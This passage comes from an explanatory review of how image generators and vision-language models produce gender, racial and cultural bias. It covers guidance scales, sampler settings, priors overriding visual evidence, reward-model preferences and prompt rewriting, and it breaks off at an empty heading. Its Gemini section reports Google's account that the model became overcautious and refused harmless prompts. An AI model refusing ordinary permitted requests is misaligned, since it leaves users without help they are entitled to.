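The sampler therefore pushes the picture towards features that distinguish, for example, pictures of engineers from pictures in general. If men are more common in pictures of engineers than in pictures in general, looking male is one of those features.

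An idealised calculation shows how strong the effect could be. If the sampler followed the formula's intended distribution exactly, the probability of a picture would be proportional to

p(x | prompt) · [p(x | prompt) / p(x)]^w

If pictures differed only in the gender of the person, the odds of a man would be

odds with guidance = odds for the prompt × (odds for the prompt / odds overall)^w

Suppose men appear in 70% of the unguided pictures of an occupation and in 50% of pictures overall. The odds for the prompt are 7 to 3, or 2.33, and the overall odds are 1, so the odds after guidance are 2.33 to the power 1 + w. At w = 1 the odds are 5.4, or about 84% men. At w = 3 they are about 30, or 97% men. The table adds two other invented cases.

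| Men in unguided pictures for the prompt | Men in pictures overall | Men at w = 1 | Men at w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 84% | 97% |
| 50% | 40% | 60% | 77% |
| 55% | 70% | 39% | 15% |

In the second case, an evenly split occupation becomes mostly male because pictures overall lean towards women. In the third, men start as the majority and end as a small minority. The change depends on how the occupation's gender split compares with that of pictures in general, so the larger group does not always gain.

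Real samplers do not follow this distribution exactly. At w = 6.5, the first row would give 99.8% men. But pictures differ in much more than gender, and the formula describes the target of guidance at one noise level, while the sampler passes through many. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls this reading of guidance idealised and local. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the intended distribution from the one the sampler produces. It proves that guidance can leave group shares unchanged under a certain condition, but for the sampler's output the proof covers only a simplified Gaussian case.

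### What guidance does in practice

To know the exact skew in the training data, Roos and colleagues trained small models on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds. Each digit had its own colour, and the researchers chose how often the two went together, for example in 90% of the pictures. With weak guidance and few steps, the digits had their usual colour less often in the output than in the data. With strong guidance, they had it more often. The results for a set of face photographs, in which most young people were women and most old people were men, went in the same direction. (The paper gives two different values for the skew in these photographs, so the size of the effect is unclear.)

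Guidance weakened some biases. In a test with ten digits and colours at w = 12, the colours of the digits 0 to 5 became more dominant, but those of 6 to 8 appeared too rarely, and the grey paired with 9 disappeared. Roos and colleagues suggest that guidance pushes colours away from the average, which is grey in this dataset. Pure red and green are far from grey and become more common, while colours closer to grey become less common. This fits the idea that a feature's distance from the average matters more than how often it occurs with the prompt.

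Kim and colleagues tested this idea with their own coloured digits. Without guidance, the colour shares were within about two percentage points of those in the training data, so guidance caused most of the amplification. About two-thirds of the change happened between the two lowest guidance settings. The researchers also tested an older form of guidance, in which a separate classifier steers the image. They trained one classifier on the original data and another on data with the colours reversed. With the same image network, the two classifiers shifted the colours in opposite directions.

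They then tested real generators on 33 occupations. For FLUX.2, a recent transformer-based model, the share of women in an occupation varied by 15.9 percentage points on average as w went from 0 to 4. The model's default, w = 3, is within that range.

The effect differed between men and women. Kim and colleagues had US workforce figures for 25 of the occupations and used four prompts for each. The table shows how often stronger guidance raised the share of the gender that holds most jobs in the occupation, and by how much when it did.

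| Model | Mostly male jobs | Mostly female jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 75.0% of prompts, by 8.4 points | 70.8% of prompts, by 5.2 points |
| FLUX.2 | 96.2% of prompts, by 18.2 points | 39.6% of prompts, by 13.1 points |

Kim and colleagues attribute this to a lean towards women when the prompt is empty, as in the second row of the invented example. They inferred the lean from the point at which the effect of guidance reverses. In occupations with fewer than about 61% women in Stable Diffusion 3, or 63% in FLUX.2, the share of women tended to fall as guidance increased. When the researchers moved the vector of the empty prompt towards "male", the turning points fell to 52% and 50%. This is good evidence for their explanation, since nothing else had changed.

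It is less clear why the empty prompt leans towards women, because the training data of both models is private. Kim and colleagues suspect that the developers rebalanced the data or the training objective. If so, an attempt to include more women inadvertently made guidance favour men. In the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was trained on LAION's mostly male pictures, the turning point was on the other side of 50%.

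Guidance had a less predictable effect on race. In Stable Diffusion 3, with four racial groups, stronger guidance increased the majority group's share in images of authors but reduced it in images of singers and scientists.

Because guidance changes the shares, a correction made at one setting may not work at another. Kim and colleagues tested a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that other researchers had fine-tuned for gender balance at w = 6.5. As w went from 1.5 to 11.5, its share of women varied by 19.3 points on average. Adjusting the empty prompt for each occupation cut this to 9.4 points, with similar image quality, but it doesn't remove a skew that exists without guidance.

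Rahman and colleagues found less change in the standard Stable Diffusion 1.5. They used CLIP to score how masculine each face looked, from 0 to 1. Lawyers scored high and librarians low across the range of guidance they examined. Jobs that are already far from an even split have little room to shift further. And if most of the change happens at low settings, as in the coloured digits, it will have happened before guidance reaches its usual strength.

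The scientists in Rahman and colleagues' images, however, scored close to 0.5 on average. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, tested the same model and three later ones and found that 82% to 99% of scientists were men. Much of the difference may come from the prompts. Rahman and colleagues asked for a lead scientist in a lab coat and goggles, while Gupta and Brown used short phrases such as "a photo of a scientist". An average near 0.5 could also mean that CLIP was unsure of the gender of faces behind goggles, rather than that half of the scientists were women.

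### The number of steps and the added noise

Users usually choose the number of steps for speed or quality, but it can also change who appears in the pictures. Roos and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and varied the number of steps from 6 to 250. The share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% and tended to rise with more steps. The change was proportionally much larger for women, whose share fell from 5.1% to 1.3%. Each setting had at least 673 usable pictures, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

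As the number of steps increased, an automatic quality score stopped improving early, but the share of men kept rising. The researchers did not estimate how many lawyers in the training data were men, so the experiment can't show whether any of these settings amplified the bias.

The coloured digits can show whether generation strengthens or weakens a bias, because the skew in the data is known. The models weakened the link between digit and colour when they used few steps and amplified it when they used many. In one experiment, the share of digits with their usual colour rose from 46% to 74%, though the digits looked much the same.

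In these small models, however, the number of steps mattered only if the sampler added fresh noise before each denoising step, which deterministic samplers do not do. The results for lawyers came from a deterministic sampler, so the rule for digits does not carry over to Stable Diffusion. There was also an exception with the face photographs, where changing the number of steps did not amplify the bias when the original diffusion sampler was used without guidance.

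Adding more fresh noise also increased the bias in the digits, but only at certain stages. The noise level started at 80 and fell to 0 in the finished picture. Adding noise between levels 40 and 5 affected the bias, while adding it earlier or later had almost no effect. Most background colours became recognisable at a level of about 15, so the sampler seems to set the colour in the middle of the process, before the fine details. Roos and colleagues did not repeat this test with faces or with Stable Diffusion, where gender may become fixed at another stage.

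The reasons for these measured effects are less certain. Roos and colleagues propose that most routes from noise to picture lead to a typical result, such as a digit in its usual colour. A random jump would then be more likely to land on such a route than to leave one, and more steps would allow more jumps. They also suggest that a sampler with few steps makes early numerical errors that lead to rarer pictures, and that later steps clean up the image without undoing the change.

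The paper has no direct test of either idea. The first can't explain the result for lawyers, because the sampler made no random jumps there. The second alone can't explain why the number of steps made no difference for digits generated without fresh noise, because deterministic samplers make numerical errors too. The paper's starting hypothesis was also that departing from a deterministic route would produce rare pictures more often, but fresh noise produced them less often. Changing the sampler is an easy way to reduce a bias somewhat, but nobody can yet predict reliably which change will work for a new model.

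### Newer kinds of generator

Many recent diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2, replace the older U-Net design with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. Kim and colleagues found that guidance still affects bias in these models. It is harder to say whether the transformer design is itself more or less biased than the U-Net.

Gupta and Brown ran four generations of Stable Diffusion with the same guidance (w = 6.5) and 30 steps. With each model, they made 100 pictures of each of 20 occupations, using five prompt wordings. The last two columns of the table show, in percentage points, the average distance from 50% men across the occupations and the average standard deviation in the share of men between wordings.

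| Model | Men in all pictures | Distance from an even split | Variation between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 28.9 | 9.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 31.5 | 12.0 |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 32.5 | 12.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 29.1 | 13.3 |

Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the only transformer-based model of the four, drew the fewest men overall, but its gender split within individual occupations was about as lopsided as version 1.5's. It drew more women in jobs that women mostly hold, but the share of men among pilots rose to 98%, from between 80% and 88% in the earlier models. It was also the most sensitive to small changes in the wording of the prompt.

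The data and text encoders changed along with the architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the transformer's effect. Using identical settings isn't quite neutral either. For example, all the pictures were 512 pixels wide, but SDXL's developers designed it for 1,024.

Developers train distilled generators, another common type, to reproduce in a few steps what a slower model does in many, often with the effect of guidance built in. A distilled model could inherit the skew of the slower model with guidance applied, and users would have no separate guidance setting to turn down. This follows from how distillation works, but the experiments above don't test it. Kim and colleagues used the "Base" version of FLUX.2, which is not distilled.

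The evidence is more direct for autoregressive generators, which produce a picture as a sequence of tokens. In *On Fairness of Unified Multimodal Large Language Model for Image Generation*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six models that both understand and generate images, most of them autoregressive. They generated 160 pictures for each of 50 occupations and measured the gap between the shares of men and women. The average gap was 0.67 for Stable Diffusion, equivalent to an 83.5% to 16.5% split. For the six models, it ranged from 0.83 (Emu3) to 0.90 (Janus-Pro), the latter equivalent to a 95% to 5% split. Their racial bias was equal to Stable Diffusion's or slightly higher.

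Gupta and Brown's test of OpenAI's GPT-image-1 seems to suggest the opposite, but the evidence is weak. GPT-image-1 drew 68.5% men in five occupations, compared with 84.5% for the four Stable Diffusion models. They chose these occupations because the Stable Diffusion models were most skewed on them, so almost any other generator would have looked less skewed. The test also included only 100 pictures from GPT-image-1.

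Liu and colleagues tried to find the source of the bias in one of their six models, VILA-U, in which a language model predicts image tokens and a decoder turns them into a picture. The matching image encoder preserved the gender of people in photographs well, and when a prompt specified a group, the finished pictures nearly always showed it. The decoder therefore seemed to reproduce what the tokens contained. The tokens for a neutral prompt such as "firefighter" were also most similar to those for the gender the model usually drew.

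They conclude that the bias comes mainly from the language model. The test shows that the bias is present before the decoder generates the image. But the "language model" here is a component that learned from both text and pictures, so the bias may still have come from the pictures.

Liu and colleagues retrained VILA-U in two ways, using the same balanced set of generated pictures each time. Training the model to generate these pictures from neutral prompts cut the gender gap from 0.89 to 0.27. Training it to describe them cut the gap only to 0.83, even though both tasks use the same language model.

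## Why do models that describe images report what they expect to see?

A vision-language model that calls a woman in a white coat a nurse may have missed a detail in the picture, such as a badge with the word "doctor". Or its language model may have received that detail and still given the more common answer. Researchers have studied how expectations override what a picture shows, mostly using images unrelated to gender or race, such as dogs with five legs.

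### From picture to answer

*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) describes the usual design, in which developers connect an already trained image encoder to a language model through a small network called a projector. The encoder produces a vector for each small square of the image, and the projector converts these into the kind of vector the language model uses for words. The language model therefore receives the image as extra tokens.

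Other designs differ mainly in how they connect the picture to the language model. InstructBLIP condenses the picture into a small set of vectors. Fuyu has no image encoder and passes the squares of the picture almost directly to the language model. Llama 3.2 Vision feeds the picture separately into some of the language model's layers instead of placing it in the token sequence.

In every design, the language model ends by giving each possible next token a score, called a logit. The scores depend on the picture and also on what was common in training, where dogs nearly always have four legs. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, measure the balance between the two as

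margin = logit(answer the picture supports) − logit(expected answer)

One test picture shows a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder, where most people would expect a parrot. If the model scored "eagle" at 5.0 and "parrot" at 6.2, the margin (the first score minus the second) would be −1.2 and the model would answer "parrot". Researchers call the expectation alone the prior, and they measure it by asking the same question without the picture.

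### Dogs with five legs

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) made small changes to images of familiar things. They used an image generator to add a leg to 91 animals and alter the logos of car and shoe brands. With code, they added or removed stars and stripes on flags and rows and columns on game boards, and removed or replaced one piece on each chessboard. They also changed optical illusions so that the well-known answer became wrong, and drew grids in which one cell broke the pattern. They then asked models neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

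Five leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered every question about unaltered pictures correctly. On the test images, they averaged 17% accuracy, and about 76% of their answers matched the usual count or pattern. Accuracy on questions about animal legs was 2%. The overall average would be about 11% without the optical illusions, which came with yes-or-no questions on which guessing scores 50%.

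Telling the models to rely only on the picture raised average accuracy by just 1.9 points, and asking them to double-check their answers raised it by 2.7. Examples had a mixed effect. After GPT-4.1 was shown one labelled picture of a normal animal and one of a five-legged animal, its accuracy on legs rose from 10% to 25%, and a hint that the next animal was unusual raised it to 61%. The same examples and hint raised the accuracy of o4-mini, a reasoning model, from 0.2% to only 8%, and some of its answers suggested that the example labels might be wrong. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports more encouraging results from two models, in which examples shifted attention towards the relevant parts of the picture.

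### Newer models

Those scores no longer describe the best models. Vo and colleagues later tested GPT-5, which averaged 31%. It counted chess pieces correctly 85% of the time but animal legs only 5% of the time.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid et al., 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of normal and altered pictures. Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the normal pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones, compared with 97.5% for people. Models gave the usual count in 39.1% of their answers to the altered pictures and another wrong count in 11.4%. They made more of these errors when a part was missing than when there was an extra one. Sonnet 5 scored 97% on normal pictures and 47.5% on altered ones, while Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller open model, scored 65% on the altered ones.

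The 49.5% does not measure how much models have improved since 2025, because these questions offered four options and guessing would score about 25%. The researchers had also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. Switching it on for four open models raised their accuracy by 3.8 points. Warning the models that some pictures were altered raised the average accuracy of all 16 by 4.3 points. The researchers did not report testing the two commercial models with reasoning on, so those models may do better in normal use.

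Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference. Alzahrani and colleagues conclude that the expectation comes from the vision side of the model and not from language alone. The result shows that recognising the animal in the picture is enough to trigger the expectation, but the language model could still store the expected number of legs. Words can also strengthen the effect, as accuracy fell by 4.5 points when Vo and colleagues printed the subject's name above the picture.

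Counting small parts seems especially hard. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 answered correctly for 15% of altered pictures in the counting task but 85% in an industrial task. Vankadaru and DuTell tested 11 open models on odd scenes like the pirate's eagle, using only cases where the model gave the expected answer without the picture. When shown the picture, the models gave the answer that matched it 64% to 82% of the time.

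They also estimated how the clarity of the picture and the strength of the expectation affect the outcome:

log-odds that the picture wins = a · log(clarity) − b · (strength of expectation) + c

Both effects were in the predicted direction in nearly every model. In tests where the researchers blurred the picture at the size the model receives, the strongest blur made models follow the picture less often, by 20 to 48 percentage points. But the two factors together explained only 3% to 10% of the variation between cases, so they can't predict a particular answer. In a shorter test, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also followed the picture more often when it was clearer.

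The opposite error also occurs, so language does not always dominate. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) asked five models for the usual fact about a subject while showing them an altered picture of it. Accuracy fell from 86–96% to 18–56% because the models reported what was in the picture.

### Does the evidence reach the language model?

Vo and colleagues tested whether the image encoder of a small model, LLaVA-OneVision, had captured an animal's fifth leg. They trained a simple classifier on the encoder's vectors for 5,598 pictures of four-legged and five-legged animals. On new pictures, the classifier was right 95% of the time. The full model was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, because it almost always answered "four".

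They conclude that the language model overrides correct visual evidence. However, a classifier trained on thousands of examples can find information that the model has never learned to use. The full model also did poorly on plain rectangles, where it had no expectation to follow. It told four from five only 66% of the time, compared with 99% for the classifier, so at least some of its failure is poor counting. The classifier still scored 89% on vectors from the language model's last layer, so most of the information was still present just before the answer.

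*When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) avoids the trained classifier by asking the models separate questions about the visual evidence. Even when all five models answered these questions correctly, their final answers were less accurate if the wording created a very strong expectation. Rewording a caption to weaken the expectation could change the answer, even though the new caption described the same things in the picture.

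Vankadaru and DuTell traced how evidence from a picture reaches a model's answer. They ran the model on a picture and replaced its internal values, one group of layers at a time, with those it produced for a greyscale copy. If the replacement lowered the margin as much as the greyscale picture itself did, the evidence must have been at that point in the network. In the early layers, the evidence was in the picture's tokens. Between 53% and 74% of the way through the network, it moved to the position where the model produces its answer.

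A small set of attention heads, which move information between tokens, accounted for much of the effect there. Disabling 20 of them turned 4% to 25% of the picture-based answers into expected ones in most designs. Tripling their strength restored the picture-based answer in only 12% to 33% of the cases where the model had given the expected one. Information took the same route when picture and expectation agreed, so the override seems to be a side effect of how these models normally process pictures.

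### From leg counts to social bias

These tests all concern facts, not social stereotypes. Almost every dog has four legs, but many doctors are women, so a model's expectation about a doctor's gender should be weaker, and a clear picture should override it more easily. The same mechanism could still explain why a model writes "nurse" when the badge is small or blurred.

Overriding visual evidence can't explain why a model guesses a lower salary for a woman than for a man, because a portrait doesn't show salary. The model fills in the missing information with an association, much as an image generator does when given the prompt "a doctor".

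Researchers measure such associations by comparing pictures that differ only in the person's apparent gender or race. *SocialCounterfactuals* (2023) generated pictures from captions that differed only in the words for these attributes, kept the pictures otherwise as similar as possible, and discarded the poor ones. *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models with Counterfactuals* (Howard, Bhiwandiwalla and colleagues, 2024) gave several models sets of matched pictures with identical open-ended prompts. The person's race, gender and body type significantly affected how toxic the models' text was and how often it contained words related to competence. However, the image generator may add stereotypes of its own, for example in the clothes.

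In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by editing only the faces in 48 real photographs. They made ten versions of each photograph, covering two genders and five racial groups, with the same clothes, pose and background. They showed the models two versions at a time and asked them to choose who earned more, who was more educated or who would be safer to approach. They asked every question twice, with the order reversed the second time, and kept only consistent answers. The table shows the share of the 45 pairings of groups in which the models chose one group nearly every time.

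| Model | Income | Education | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 74% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 68% | 7% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 63% | 1% | 21% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 59% | 16% | 28% |

The models tended to choose men as the higher earners and women as safer to approach. On income, they often chose White men and rarely chose Black women. These choice rates exaggerate the size of the bias, because a model with only a slight preference can choose the same group every time when it is forced to pick one. The models also refused often, and these refusals account for most of the 19% of comparisons that the researchers discarded.

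The direction of a bias could depend on the format of the question. GPT-5 tended to pick the man as more educated when comparing two faces, but rated women's education higher when shown one face at a time. In another test, the models recommended a salary based on a portrait and a short biography. Changing only the face changed the salary. The racial gaps in salary were largest for CEOs and shrank or reversed in some other occupations.

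Chen and colleagues also compared Gemini's answers for the edited photographs with its answers for an earlier set of ordinary ones. When Gemini estimated salaries, its answers for men differed from its overall pattern less than half as much with the edited photographs. This suggests that clothes and surroundings cause part of the bias found in ordinary photographs, although the two sets differed in other ways. The edits may also have slightly changed a person's apparent age or expression. The study's models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

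### Image encoder or language model?

Causal mediation analysis is a way to measure how much of an effect passes through one part of a model. Suppose a model gives the answer "doctor" a score of 2.0 for a photograph of a man and 1.0 for the same photograph with a woman's face. The total effect of the change is −1.0. The researcher then runs the model on the woman's photograph again, but replaces the values in one layer with those stored from the man's photograph. If the score rises to 1.4, then

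indirect effect (through the layer) = 1.0 − 1.4 = −0.4

direct effect (by all other routes) = −1.0 − (−0.4) = −0.6

The layer carries 40% of the effect. Repeating the measurement for each layer shows which layers the answer is most sensitive to. The percentages don't add up to 100% because later layers pass on much of what earlier ones contained.

Weng, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Images Speak Louder than Words*, applied this method to GLIP, a model that finds objects from a list of names. They measured bias as

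Bias = Σ_objects | false alarms with men − false alarms with women |

If GLIP wrongly reports a handbag in 6% of pictures of women and 2% of pictures of men, the difference adds 0.04 to its bias score. Its total score on one dataset was 1.434. Masking the people in the pictures lowered the score by 33%, while replacing "man" and "woman" in the text with "person" lowered it by 15%. Changing only the attention heads in the image encoder had about half the effect of masking the people. Weng and colleagues conclude that images contribute about twice as much bias as text.

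That comparison favours the image side. A mask removes the whole person, including clothes and posture, while the text was mostly a list of objects with few gender words to replace. The score also contains some noise, since comparing two random halves of the men's pictures gave 0.278.

In *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a different result with models that answer questions. They kept the photograph fixed and changed the gender in the question, for example from "Is there a female doctor in the photo?" to "Is there a male doctor in the photo?" In LLaVA-1.5 7B, the last language layer carried 65% of the effect on one dataset and the image layers about 35%. On a second dataset, the figures were 28% and 24%. In InstructBLIP, the image layers carried almost none of the effect, but they dominated when the question did not mention an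 occupation.

This experiment provides little evidence about stereotypes. If the photograph shows a woman, an unbiased model should also switch from "yes" to "no" when the question changes, so much of the effect comes from the model answering correctly. The result for LLaVA's image layers is also puzzling. Its image encoder processes only the picture, which was the same for both questions, so replacing the encoder's values should have changed nothing.

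Zhao and colleagues also tested whether their measurements could help developers choose which layers to correct. They weakened six layers, one at a time, and found only a weak correlation (0.33) between a layer's measured effect and the drop in their bias score. Weakening the layer with the second-largest effect barely changed the score. Weakening the image layers lowered the score considerably, but they warn that this may have damaged the model's vision and made the model answer "no" more often.

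The two studies changed different inputs in different kinds of models, so neither refutes the other or gives a general figure for how much bias comes from each part. Researchers could run a better test with face-edited photographs like those of Chen and colleagues, keeping the question fixed, changing only the face, and following the effect through the layers as Vankadaru and DuTell did with objects.

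## What do preference tuning and prompt rewriting do to bias?

After pretraining, two further steps can change who appears in a generator's pictures. Developers tune the model on people's preferences, and many also have a language model rewrite the user's prompt before the generator receives it. Both steps are mainly meant to improve the pictures. Either can add a bias, although developers sometimes use prompt rewriting to correct one.

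### How preference tuning works

Preference tuning starts with people comparing pictures made from the same prompt. For Pick-a-Pic, a large public dataset, users of a web app clicked on the picture they preferred. For another, HPD, raters ranked several pictures by quality and by fit with the prompt. Developers then train a reward model, a network that gives a picture and its prompt a score r. A common training loss for each pair is

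L = −log σ(r(preferred picture) − r(rejected picture))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns the difference in scores into a probability. The loss is small when the preferred picture scores well above the rejected one. The formula doesn't distinguish between reasons for a choice, so if raters favour both sharp pictures and young faces, the score will rise with both.

PickScore, HPS and ImageReward are widely used reward models. Developers fine-tune image generators to score higher on them, use the scores to choose the best of several pictures, or adjust a single picture's starting noise to raise its score.

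### How a slight preference becomes a large skew

Suppose raters who compare equally good pictures of groups A and B choose A 55% of the time. A reward model that learns this exactly will score A higher by log(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2. Many tuning methods aim for high scores but penalise the generator for moving away from its original output, with a constant β that sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum,

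odds of A after tuning = odds of A before tuning × e^(score difference / β)

If the generator originally drew both groups equally often, β = 1 gives 55% A, β = 0.1 gives 88%, and β = 0.05 gives 98%. With no penalty, the optimum is to draw only A. Real tuning usually stops short of the optimum but still shifts the output toward A.

Choosing the best of several pictures can have a similar effect without any training. Suppose a system generates four equally good pictures, each as likely to show A as B. A selector with even a slight but consistent preference for A will pick A whenever at least one of the four shows it, which happens 15 times out of 16. Real pictures also differ in quality, which weakens the effect.

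### What raters and reward models prefer

In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026), 47 people ranked sets of four faces by either image quality or aesthetic preference. The researchers told them that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Even among the real photographs, participants tended to give higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive. This tendency was weaker, but still present, when they ranked by image quality. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the pictures, so liking a picture may also have raised its attractiveness rating.

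The researchers then edited 100 faces along 40 attributes and scored the results with five reward models. For four of the models, "attractive" had the strongest correlation with the score, at 0.49 to 0.68, but for ImageReward its correlation was only 0.30. This may be because ImageReward's raters were instructed to judge fidelity, harmlessness and fit with the prompt rather than personal taste.

Fine-tuning generators on such scores made the faces they produced noticeably younger and more female. Optimisation could also override the user's request. For the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", adjusting the noise to raise the HPSv2.1 score increased the average attractiveness of one generator's faces from 0.15 to 0.87, on a scale from 0 to 1. A simple correction to the scores removed much of the link with attractiveness, in one case cutting the correlation from 0.33 to 0.09.

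Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, used the same kind of noise optimisation to study race. They searched for starting noise that made a generator draw, for example, an Asian woman when the prompt was only "a photo of a doctor". They then changed the noise in small steps:

new noise = old noise + η · gradient of [K(noise) + λ · R(picture, prompt)]

R is the reward, η is the step size, K keeps the noise within a normal range, and λ sets the weight of the reward. After optimisation with HPS, a classifier labelled the person as White in 89.2% of the pictures that had originally shown someone who was not White. The figure was 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP.

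Some of this shift may come from the generator's own default. Noise that produces a rarer group is hard to find, so almost any change to it could bring back the usual White doctor. But reversing the procedure to lower the score preserved people's original apparent race more often, which suggests that the reward models contributed. HPS and ImageReward also ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest in sets of existing pictures that differed mainly in race and gender, even when the prompt was a negative word such as "dishonest".

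The effects on gender depended on the reward model. After optimisation with ImageReward, more than 39% of the pictures that had shown women showed men. PickScore raised the share of pictures flagged as sexual by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. For occupations, the reward models tended to give higher scores to the gender that mostly holds the job.

The evidence of a preference for a particular skin tone is much weaker. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* simulates choosing the best of four pictures. With AI-generated faces, LAION's aesthetic scorer shifted the choice towards darker skin by about one step on a six-step scale. With 210 real photographs, the shift almost disappeared. HPSv2 favoured darker skin in generated faces and slightly lighter skin in real ones. This doesn't contradict the results on race, because apparent race also depends on hair and facial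 features.

A reward model can also miss what makes a picture culturally accurate. A Hindu wedding usually has a sacred fire, but a user may not think to mention it, and a score based on the words of the prompt rises little when the picture includes one. Chang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling*, trained a small model on pairs of pictures, covering ten countries, that people had rated for such details. It picked the preferred picture 83.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for GPT-4o. Part of that lead may come from training on pairs from the same benchmark, and the researchers had removed the pairs on which human scores were closest.

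### One generator, three reward models

The audits above mostly examine scores or single pictures. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of tuning by training the same video generator with three image reward models. To measure each reward model's gender preference, they compared its average scores for pictures of men and women doing the same things. The table gives the difference between the two averages, measured in standard deviations.

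| Reward model used in tuning | Its own preference | Men in the videos | White people in the videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% | 89% |
| HPSv2.0 | Men, by 0.60 | 96% | 87% |
| HPSv2.1 | Women, by 0.10 | 61% | 93% |
| PickScore | Women, by 0.12 | 69% | 88% |

The share of men was measured on prompts that named an ethnicity but no gender, and the share of White people on prompts that used only "a person". Tuning shifted the gender balance toward each reward model's preference. Two reward models with a slight preference for women lowered the share of men by 20 to 30 percentage points, so a reward model's bias can also offset a generator's.

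None of the three made much difference to the dominance of White people. The paper describes the balance as better after tuning with HPSv2.1, but its score compares each group with an equal share among only the groups that appeared. After that tuning, only White and Middle Eastern people appeared, which made the White lead look smaller even though the White share had risen. (The last column of the table converts the scores back into shares.)

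Cai and colleagues also built two reward models, one from pairs in which the man was always preferred and one from pairs in which the woman was. Tuning with the first raised the share of men to 98%, and tuning with the second lowered it to 65%. Since only the preference data differed, this is good evidence that the preferences caused the change. The bias in the public datasets is less clear. When raters had to choose between a man and a woman, they favoured men in 18 of 26 activities in HPD and women in 11 of 18 in Pick-a-Pic. The second result could easily be due to chance, and the first might be too.

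### Rewriting the prompt

A prompt rewriter might turn "a doctor" into "a South Asian woman in her forties, in a white coat, standing in a bright hospital corridor". The added detail usually improves the picture, and the developer can instruct the rewriter to vary the people. Adobe's Firefly seems to have been an early example. AlgorithmWatch's *Some image generators produce more problematic stereotypes than others* compared it with two rivals. Firefly showed a wider range of skin tones and genders, apparently because it rewrote prompts, though the results could be clumsy.

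Users usually can't turn rewriting off, and on a website they often can't see the new prompt. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, collected rewritten prompts from DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5 through the developers' programming interfaces. They wrote 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", and made versions for 31 combinations of language and place. They measured how far naming a place changed the rewritten prompt:

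distance = 1 − cos(rewritten prompt without a place, rewritten prompt with a place)

The average distance was smallest for the United States, at 0.21 to 0.31 depending on the system, and reached 0.47 for Finland. This suggests that the rewriters treat the United States as the default. But some of the difference may come from language, because the Finnish prompts were in Finnish, while the American prompts and the prompts without a place were in English.

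For Switzerland, most of the rewritten prompts contained at least one of the ten most distinctive words that the rewriters added, such as "alpine" and "chalet", whatever the subject. The words they added for Egypt included "pyramid" and "pharaonic", and for Mexico "sombrero" and "cactus".

To test whether these words affect the pictures, Urman and colleagues gave the original and rewritten prompts to two open generators that have no rewriter. They tested only English prompts about four countries, using the rewrites from GPT-Image-1.5. Kangaroos were a distinctive feature of the pictures of Australia only when the prompts were rewritten, and the same was true of cobblestones and pubs in the pictures of the United Kingdom. In pictures of India, the generators drew bindis and dhotis even from the original prompts, and rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. The rewriter therefore adds stereotypes,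 but some would remain without it.

### Google's Gemini in February 2024

Google's well-known attempt to correct bias in an image generator went wrong within weeks. In early February 2024, the company added image generation to its Gemini app, using its Imagen 2 model. Gizmodo (2024) reported that the app had produced images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and that it apparently refused to draw White people. Google paused the generation of images of people. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported that critics, including Elon Musk, were calling the company "woke".

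Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google wanted the app to work for users all over the world. In his account, someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog would probably want to see a range of people, but someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they asked for.

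According to Raghavan, the system had two faults. Google had tuned it to show a range of people but had not allowed for prompts where a range was clearly wrong, which explains the Vikings. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts it treated as sensitive. A better rule about when to vary people would fix the first fault but not necessarily the second.

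Raghavan mentioned only "tuning" and didn't explain whether Google had trained the model differently, added instructions to users' prompts, or both. People often cite the case as an example of prompt rewriting, but Google's account doesn't confirm that.

### The cost in historical accuracy

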